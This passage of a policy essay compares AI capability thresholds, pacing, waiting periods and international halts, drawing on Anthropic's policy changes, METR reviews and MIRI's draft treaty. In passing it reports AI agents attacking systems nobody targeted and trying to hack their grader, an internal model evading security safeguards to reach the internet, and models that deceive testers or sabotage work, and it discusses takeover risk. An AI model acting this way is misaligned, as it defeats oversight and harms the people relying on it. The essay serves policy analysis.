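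### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Another argument against a promise to stop is that it gives a company a reason to deny that its model has reached the threshold. Test results are often ambiguous, so someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be. For example, a company might value preventing a disaster at 100 units and declare that its model has reached the threshold whenever the expected benefit exceeds what it would lose by declaring. If it would have to add filters and lose 5 units, it would declare once it thought the chance that the model was dangerous was above 5%. If it would have to halt while rivals continued and lose 80 units, it would wait until that chance was above 80%. A promise to halt may therefore take effect later than a promise to add filters.

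Anthropic's record is consistent with this. In May 2025 it could not tell whether a model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It later said it had been able to do so at reasonable cost. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

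This shows how much depended on the judgment of people whose employer stood to lose from a different answer. It does not show bad faith, since the company published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, although its policy required a similar analysis only after a model crossed a threshold.

The same difficulty returned in the summer. The policy's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and Zinner reports METR's calculation that the figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the models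 had not crossed it.

Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Under its new policy, crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause. Supporters of the policy can see the announcement as a benefit, because a company facing a costly halt might have kept such important information quiet. But one case is weak evidence, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to disclose. METR had just published its review, and Anthropic was about to sell shares and had to tell investors about major risks.

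If a company loses nothing by declaring that it has crossed a threshold, it will declare this honestly, but the threshold will not hold it back. A company could avoid this trade-off by letting an outside assessor decide whether it has crossed the threshold, since the assessor does not lose revenue when the answer is yes. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough, but under its current policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make that decision.

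### How small additions to risk accumulate

A policy that depends on what rivals do relies heavily on judgments of marginal risk, so it is exposed to the "risk creep" the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

Suppose that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe starts at 1% a year, that two developers take turns releasing models, and that each release raises the existing risk by 10%. After five releases each, the chance is 2.6% a year. Each release added less than a quarter of a percentage point, so each developer could truthfully say every time that it had barely changed the risk. A limit fixed at 1.5% would have stopped the fifth of the ten releases, which took the chance from 1.46% to 1.61%.

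Supporters of thresholds that depend on rivals reply that one developer's refusal to release a model may not lower the total risk. If the company due to make the sixth release declines and its rival releases an equivalent model three months later, the annual chance of catastrophe still rises from 1.61% to 1.77%, only three months late. The delay reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that prevents 4,000 expected deaths, which is a substantial benefit. But the risk still rises with each release, and the company may have lost customers and influence that it could have used to make later models safer.

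This reply assumes that the rival's schedule is fixed. If the rival is hurrying because it lost customers to the first company's last model, restraint by the first company will slow the rival too. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that assumes its competitors set the pace will underestimate what it could achieve by slowing down.

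Anthropic's policy has a partial safeguard against this accumulation. If the company judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A reader of several such reports could see the total risk rising. However, the policy sets no limit on that total, and a single company could not enforce one, because most of the risk may come from other developers.

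### Criticism of the conditional position

Critics doubt that Anthropic's restraint will achieve much if it waits for everyone else. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of its plan to slow development must apply across the industry. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business to investors. If he is right that it is more willing than it lets on, Anthropic may be more cautious than its formal commitments suggest. But it told its new shareholders little about such sacrifices, and they may resist them.

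Anthropic drew broader criticism on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

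A developer can believe that a race is dangerous and also that leaving it would make matters worse, so the charge of inconsistency is not decisive. Anthropic's difficulty is that any developer could make this argument. Each can point to a less careful rival, real or expected, and each benefits from concluding that it should continue. Anthropic also changed its policy before the problem appeared, as it acknowledged at the time.

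Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, which required a pause when the company's own safeguards were inadequate, even if better ones were possible.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which he published the day Anthropic released the new policy. He expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have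 thought the company had bound itself.

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic withdrew less in February than its critics think. But his defense also means that rivals could never safely rely on the 2023 promise. A competitor that paused because Anthropic had promised to do the same would have been trusting a document that Anthropic's board could change and eventually did.

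## The case for limiting the speed of development instead

A developer bound by a capability threshold may work as fast as it likes until a model nears the limit. Advocates of pacing want to control the speed itself. They argue that safety work takes time, because researchers have to study a model to learn how it misbehaves, engineers build safeguards, and governments write rules. If a much stronger model arrives while this work is half done, the safeguards will suit a model the company has already replaced.

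A speed limit can also help when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff, where even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake early because the brakes may be weak. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as "flattening the curve", with developers going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. Leicht prefers this to a pause because an industry that halts may have to resume later from a worse position.

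### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. He fears that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Anthropic had already published some evidence of the change in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not always mean a better model, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is a better guide.

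His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misguided but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he does not treat this as one company's failure.

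Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

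He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took only the first of these steps on its own.

In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
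2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

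Only the fourth principle limits speed directly. The fifth, which Amodei calls "pacing the frontier", is a legally binding capability threshold, so he wants both speed limits and thresholds.

Westover would rely much less on thresholds. If a company must make a convincing case that a model is safe before deploying it, reviewers need a way to judge the case, and nobody yet knows how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects reviewers to face heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Blocking deployments also wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a company's research ideas and building dangerous models themselves. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published Westover's essay, prefers to slow the research directly.

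### How the waiting period works

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. Normally, a company's staff can use a new model to write code and run experiments for the next one as soon as training ends. During the wait, they would have to use an older model for that work, and testers would have time to look for deception or sabotage before engineers came to rely on the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Amodei describing the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In a nuclear reactor, operators lower control rods into the core to slow the reaction.

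Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a wait of only 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research into making future models more capable, though its staff may still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic has not offered to adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström (2026), who wants companies to stop altogether, objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on its competitors.

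Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model until at least January. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

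The same report says that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This delay may slow self-improvement more than Anthropic's pause in public releases does.

### The threshold inside a speed limit

Limiting speed still requires deciding which models must wait. Amodei's proposed law would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's 14-day rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Both are thresholds, but they are defined relative to earlier models rather than by a fixed level of danger.

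A developer could avoid waiting by improving its models in small steps if regulators compare them with the wrong baseline. Suppose "significantly greater" means at least 10% better on some agreed scale, and a company trains a series of models, each 4% better than the one before. If regulators compare each model with its immediate predecessor, none has to wait. If they compare each with the last model that completed a wait, the third new model is about 12% better and has to wait.

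annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes the second comparison. Developers would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model that they wanted to use. If the model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, they could use it only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The proposal also includes an absolute minimum level of capability, so that harmless models do not have to wait. Even this speed limit therefore contains a fixed capability threshold.

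A relative threshold is easier to apply in some ways. Developers already compare their models with earlier ones, and can do so without working out how a model might cause a catastrophe. They also have less reason to deny that a model has crossed the threshold, since a wait of a few weeks would set them back much less than an indefinite halt. But general improvement is a rough guide to danger. A model could become much better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous, or improve only slightly overall but gain the one skill an attacker lacked.

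A limit on computing power would avoid the need to judge which model is significantly better. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift computing power away from capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and uses most of the rest to serve customers. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and a company could try to label such work as safety research.

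### Who has endorsed pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could support developing these tools without wanting to slow down yet.

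Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, an investor's newsletter post, that the heads of four competing companies backed the idea in Amodei's September essay within hours: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

Nobody who made these endorsements committed to a particular speed. Leicht points out that it is much easier to favor pacing in general than to defend any of the flawed ways of doing it. While the idea stays vague, opponents can attack measures its supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits no real measure would bring.

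OpenAI has both endorsed the idea and acted on it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit would be a moving capability threshold, and if governments raised it slowly, it would also limit the speed of development.

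### How much time the delays would buy

Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, but his critics Gould and Bostock calculate that his proposals would gain far less. Using the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI speeds up its own development, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

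The delays are short because research continues during the wait with a model that is only slightly worse. If each new model makes research 10% faster, a company using the old model does in 60 days what would have taken about 55 with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets it back only five or six days. These delays add up over successive models, but each is much shorter than the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland also works at the AI Futures Project and uses its model, so the two estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The actual delays could be shorter, because Lifland assumes that the wait would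 apply to every small improvement, while a rule that covered only "significantly" better models would exempt some of them.

Lifland finds that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the true figure may be slightly higher, while the company's other research continues. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay may greatly weaken Anthropic's competitive position, but it gives everyone else very little extra time to prepare.

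Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter measure, capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's computing from January 2027, would delay the rapid acceleration they expect by about a year. That could meet the lower end of Amodei's goal. They think even this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something more lasting. Lifland thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

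Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race by trying to lead the field, and that its safety standards remain badly inadequate.

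METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up gave such critics more evidence. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) takes it as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months. But METR published its estimate less than two months after Amodei's September essay and compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether the company slowed down after he called for it. It also supports his claim that AI is speeding up AI research.

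In October, before METR's report, Amodei defended Anthropic by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). That is a real commercial sacrifice, but a company can still use a model it keeps from customers to build the next one. The 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining that he announced after METR's report address that problem more directly, although they are small.

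### When safety research stalls

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes independently, says that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. A speed limit and a fixed threshold both restrain capabilities, but they fail in different ways when safety progress or risk evaluation is missing.

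Suppose the best models score 40 on a capability scale, gain 5 points a month, and become dangerous at 100 without better safeguards. Researchers expect to finish those safeguards in month 18, but their work stalls and they finish in month 36. Regulators could stop developers at 100 until the safeguards are ready, halve the speed of progress, or do both.

| Month | Threshold at 100 | Half speed | Both |
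|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 100, must stop | 70 | 70 |
| 18 (safeguards expected) | 100, still stopped | 85 | 85 |
| 24 | 100, still stopped | 100, continues | 100, must stop |
| 36 (safeguards ready) | 100, may resume | 130 | 100, may resume |

If the research finishes on time, half speed alone is enough, because the safeguards arrive six months before anyone needs them. If the research stalls, half speed only delays the danger, and developers still spend a year above the dangerous level without adequate safeguards. The threshold alone keeps them below that level until the research is done, but it stops them for two years, during which they will press regulators to accept weaker safeguards. With both rules, the stop lasts only one year.

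A speed limit is more useful when regulators set the threshold too high. Suppose they set it at a capability score of 100, but models become dangerous at 90. Developers working at full speed would reach 90 in month 10 and would not have to stop until they reached 100 in month 12. At half speed, they would take four months to go from 90 to 100, so testers would have two more months to notice the mistake.

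A fixed waiting period has the same weakness as half speed. It ends after 60 days whether or not researchers have solved the problems that testers found. The agency in Amodei's proposal could keep extending the wait until researchers solved them, but it would then need to decide how safe is safe enough, as it would under a threshold.

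## The case for stopping before any threshold is reached

A threshold protects people only if it is set below the level at which models become dangerous. Some critics of competitive AI development think nobody knows where that level is. They add that the first model to pass it may do irreversible damage, so developers would get no chance to correct a limit they had set too high. They want developers to stop building more capable models now and resume only when people know how to do so safely.

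### Driving in fog

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that you can hardly see your own hand. He first described Amodei's call for pacing as a proposal to slow down to about 50 km/h, even though the driver needs to stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 km/h.

The driver in Westover's comparison may know where the edge is, but Häggström's driver cannot see it, so no stopping point counts as early enough.

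Nobody can say which capabilities would let an AI system take control from people, and people might not be able to take control back. Developers normally find the limits of a technology by trial and error, but that method fails if people cannot recover from the first serious error. A threshold set by guesswork may be too high to stop development before a system becomes dangerous. So developers who want to continue should first show that the risk is small, as Häggström argued in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He thinks their tests cannot show this, partly because a capable model could deceive its testers.

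Häggström also warns against accepting a fixed risk for each model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction. If developers applied that figure to every release separately, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases. This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent. If one model proves harmless, a very similar one probably is too, so the actual cumulative risk would be lower.

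*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to think such thresholds are hard to see. A human brain is much like a chimpanzee's but three or four times larger, and nobody knows which change let humans reach the moon. To cross a similar threshold, AI might need only a similar increase in size, or it might need a new design and a decade of research. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the possibility of a sudden jump as a reason to act early, but their argument does not depend on one, since they expect AI that surpasses people to be fatal even if it arrives slowly.

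### Ten steps toward an unknown edge

Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten equal steps of capability. At the start, each step has a one in ten chance of being the one that crosses it. But a developer that has safely taken five steps knows the level lies in the remaining five, so its next step has a one in five chance of crossing it, and after nine safe steps the tenth is certain to.

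The rising risk depends on the assumption that the danger lies within ten steps. The table compares this assumption with two others. In the third column, there is only a 50% chance that the danger lies within the ten steps. In the last column, every step carries the same risk, either 20% or 2%, but nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely at the start.

| Next step, if all earlier ones were safe | Danger surely within ten steps | 50% chance that it is | Constant risk, 20% or 2% |
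|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 5th | 16.7% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 10th | 100% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The risk falls in the last column because each safe step is evidence that the steps were never very dangerous. People who don't know where the danger lies cannot be sure which column describes their situation, so they should not assume that a safe record makes the next step riskier.

The case for stopping can still hold, because the first step is already risky in all three columns. The assumption that the edge lies within ten steps is a bigger problem. If the edge were equally likely to lie anywhere in the next thousand steps, the first would carry a risk of only 0.1%. Uncertainty about where the edge is makes the next step dangerous only if the edge could be close. The example also leaves out warnings. If tests caught nine in ten crossings in time for developers to stop, each step's one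 in ten risk would fall to one in a hundred.

Whether a one in ten risk is worth taking depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do. If a step brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 20 units of harm, the first step has an expected harm of 2 units, twice its benefit, and nobody should take it. If a catastrophe would do only 5 units of harm, the first step is worth taking, and so are the next four, by which point the developer has run a 50% risk overall. Irreversibility matters because it makes the harm so large. If people could reliably recover, it would be acceptable to find the danger point by crossing it.

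Halving the speed of development would not change these numbers, because developers would take the same steps later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes two dangers. The danger of advancing to a stronger model depends on how much capability increases, while the danger of having a model in use builds up over time. Slowing down leaves the first danger unchanged and gives the second more time to build up. A pause removes the first danger only for as long as the pause lasts, and the second continues to build up during it.

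By this reasoning, delay of either kind helps mainly if people use it to learn how to make the later steps safer. Gan models a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path with a smaller share of a much larger supply. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This version assumes safety research has only the minimum productivity needed to keep the monthly risk under a set ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than a year. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. Nobody knows whether safety research is that productive, and a year is too short if it is less so.

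### A draft agreement to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks the halt may have to last decades to allow time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A less pessimistic forecast can also support a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that a 10% chance of extinction is a common expert estimate. They argue that even this risk is far above what governments accept from nuclear power.

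A draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to consent in writing, and officials could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ operations.

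Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow.

These limits would prohibit training at scales developers have already reached. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the permitted maximum, and according to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

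Supporters of stopping early would limit the computation used in training because an inspector can estimate it before a run starts. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Computation is only a proxy for capability, but a rule based on measured capability would take effect after the model exists, which may be too late. Governments would then have to control everyone who ran the model as well as everyone who trained one. If the model could automate AI research, it might also find more efficient methods that made the limits on hardware useless. Waiting also leaves more chips to track down and gives governments more time to build secret facilities.

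A cap on computation would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴, far more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training and more powerful general models. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

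### When a ban could end

A month before MIRI published its draft, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon among the early signatories, so the demand has support well beyond AI researchers.

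The ban could be lifted only with both scientific agreement and public support. Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions, including years of demonstrated success on alignment problems, strong controls against misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project.

Scientists may find it hard to agree that superintelligence is safe while nobody is allowed to build anything close to it. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about stronger models from those of 2023, and the same is true at each later level of capability, a halt could prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to end it. Researchers could still study existing models, which are far more capable than those of 2023, but it is unclear how much this would teach them about superintelligence.

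### A halt also needs a line

Critics can point out that MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is itself a threshold, and that the people who chose it say they do not know where the danger begins. The Statement has a similar problem, because someone must decide which projects count as developing superintelligence. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the proposed ban roughly covers any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so people who disagree about that chance will disagree about what the ban forbids.

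Supporters of a halt can reply that their limit only has to be safely below the dangerous level, and that experience with existing models gives some evidence of what is safe. Losing money and useful technology because the limit is too low would be less serious than the irreversible catastrophe that may follow if it is too high.

This is a good reply for a line that developers have not yet passed. It has become weaker since MIRI wrote the draft, which is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up that research considerably, and the draft would let people keep using existing models. Officials might therefore have to restrict how people use those models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that further advances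 could undermine it.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) thinks the loss could be far greater. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, someone who expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, but would live another 400 if it went well, gains life expectancy from developing it as long as the chance that it kills them is below 90%.

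Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Patients also choose surgery for themselves, whereas AI companies would be choosing for everyone. Häggström argues that companies need democratic consent, though he does not think every person should have a veto, since that would block almost any large project.

Pausing AI development also differs from abandoning it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% now and ten years of research would cut it to 10%. A person with a 10% chance of dying during those ten years would raise their chance of a good outcome from 50% to 81% by waiting. If the research achieved nothing, waiting would lower that chance to 45%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could favor a halt, if they expect safety research to succeed.

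Some of AI's benefits would continue under a halt. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and people could keep finding new uses for existing models.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström argues that opponents of a moratorium must be counting on AI progress to stall or on alignment to prove easy. But Bostrom's argument shows that someone can take the danger seriously and still oppose a moratorium because they think the potential benefits are worth the risk.

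### Who gains by defecting

Scher and colleagues accept that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will overtake them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the halt must cover every country. Their draft agreement would enforce it first through export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort allows cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. It also depends on countries being able to verify one another's compliance.

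Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might not want to defect because at most one side can win a race, and the winner would suffer with everyone else if people lost control of the technology. This argument will restrain a government that believes the next step carries a one in ten chance of disaster, but not one that thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

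MIRI's draft agreement would leave the world's AI chips intact so that people could keep using today's models, but a country that broke the agreement could then move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but far fewer governments would sign. Enforcing the agreement by striking a nuclear-armed country's data center could start a war. MIRI answers that states frightened of superintelligence might attack even without an agreement, and that an agreement would give them other ways to stop its development.

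Häggström thinks companies should stop even if their rivals do not, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. One company's stop would directly delay the danger only briefly, since its closest rivals are only months behind. Häggström's side in this debate calls its position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness, if a leading company's decision to give up its business over the danger persuaded governments to act.

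## The case against tying development to thresholds

Supporters of thresholds, pacing and a halt all want to restrain developers because of what their models can do or might soon do. Opponents would leave development mostly alone. They argue that the harm from AI depends mainly on how people use it and defend against it, that limits protect established companies, that a country restraining its own developers lets its rivals take the lead, and that delay means more deaths and less economic growth. Many also doubt that testers can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, but these four arguments would matter even if the tests were perfect.

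### Defending the targets

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish the criminal's request from a marketing department's. If its developer blocked all such requests, the marketers would lose a useful tool. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the criminal without restricting the model, and they also work against emails written by people.

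Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs to make it less likely and to limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands and so relies on a single barrier. Suppose an attacker has to get past three separate defenses, and each stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. Only 0.8% of attempts succeed, rising to 4% if one defense fails completely. A restriction on the model that stops 95% of attempts lets 5% through, and it stops nothing once attackers have an equivalent model without the restriction.

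They expect that to happen quickly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models next, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. The essay notes that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

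Resilience can replace thresholds only if defenders can use a new capability about as soon as attackers can, and do use it. Programs that automatically find software flaws are an encouraging precedent, because they have been free to everyone for years and have mainly helped defenders. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it.

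Supporters of thresholds can reply that society needs both restrictions on models and other defenses. Adding the restriction on the model to the three defenses in the example would cut successful attempts from 0.8% to 0.04%, if attackers who get past one barrier are no better than others at getting past the rest. A delay of a few months is also more valuable if hospitals spend it repairing their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, because they say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare if governments do the testing well.

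Resilience is a less convincing defense against dangers that begin inside an AI company, where a model could sabotage research before anyone outside could stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such catastrophic misbehavior speculative. They expect organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, but AI companies have since become a counterexample. Anthropic describes its own move from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write entire files.

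Good behavior on minor tasks is also weak evidence if a model can pretend to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. A supporter of thresholds could agree and still ask developers to solve it before they build a more capable model.

### Who gains from a limit

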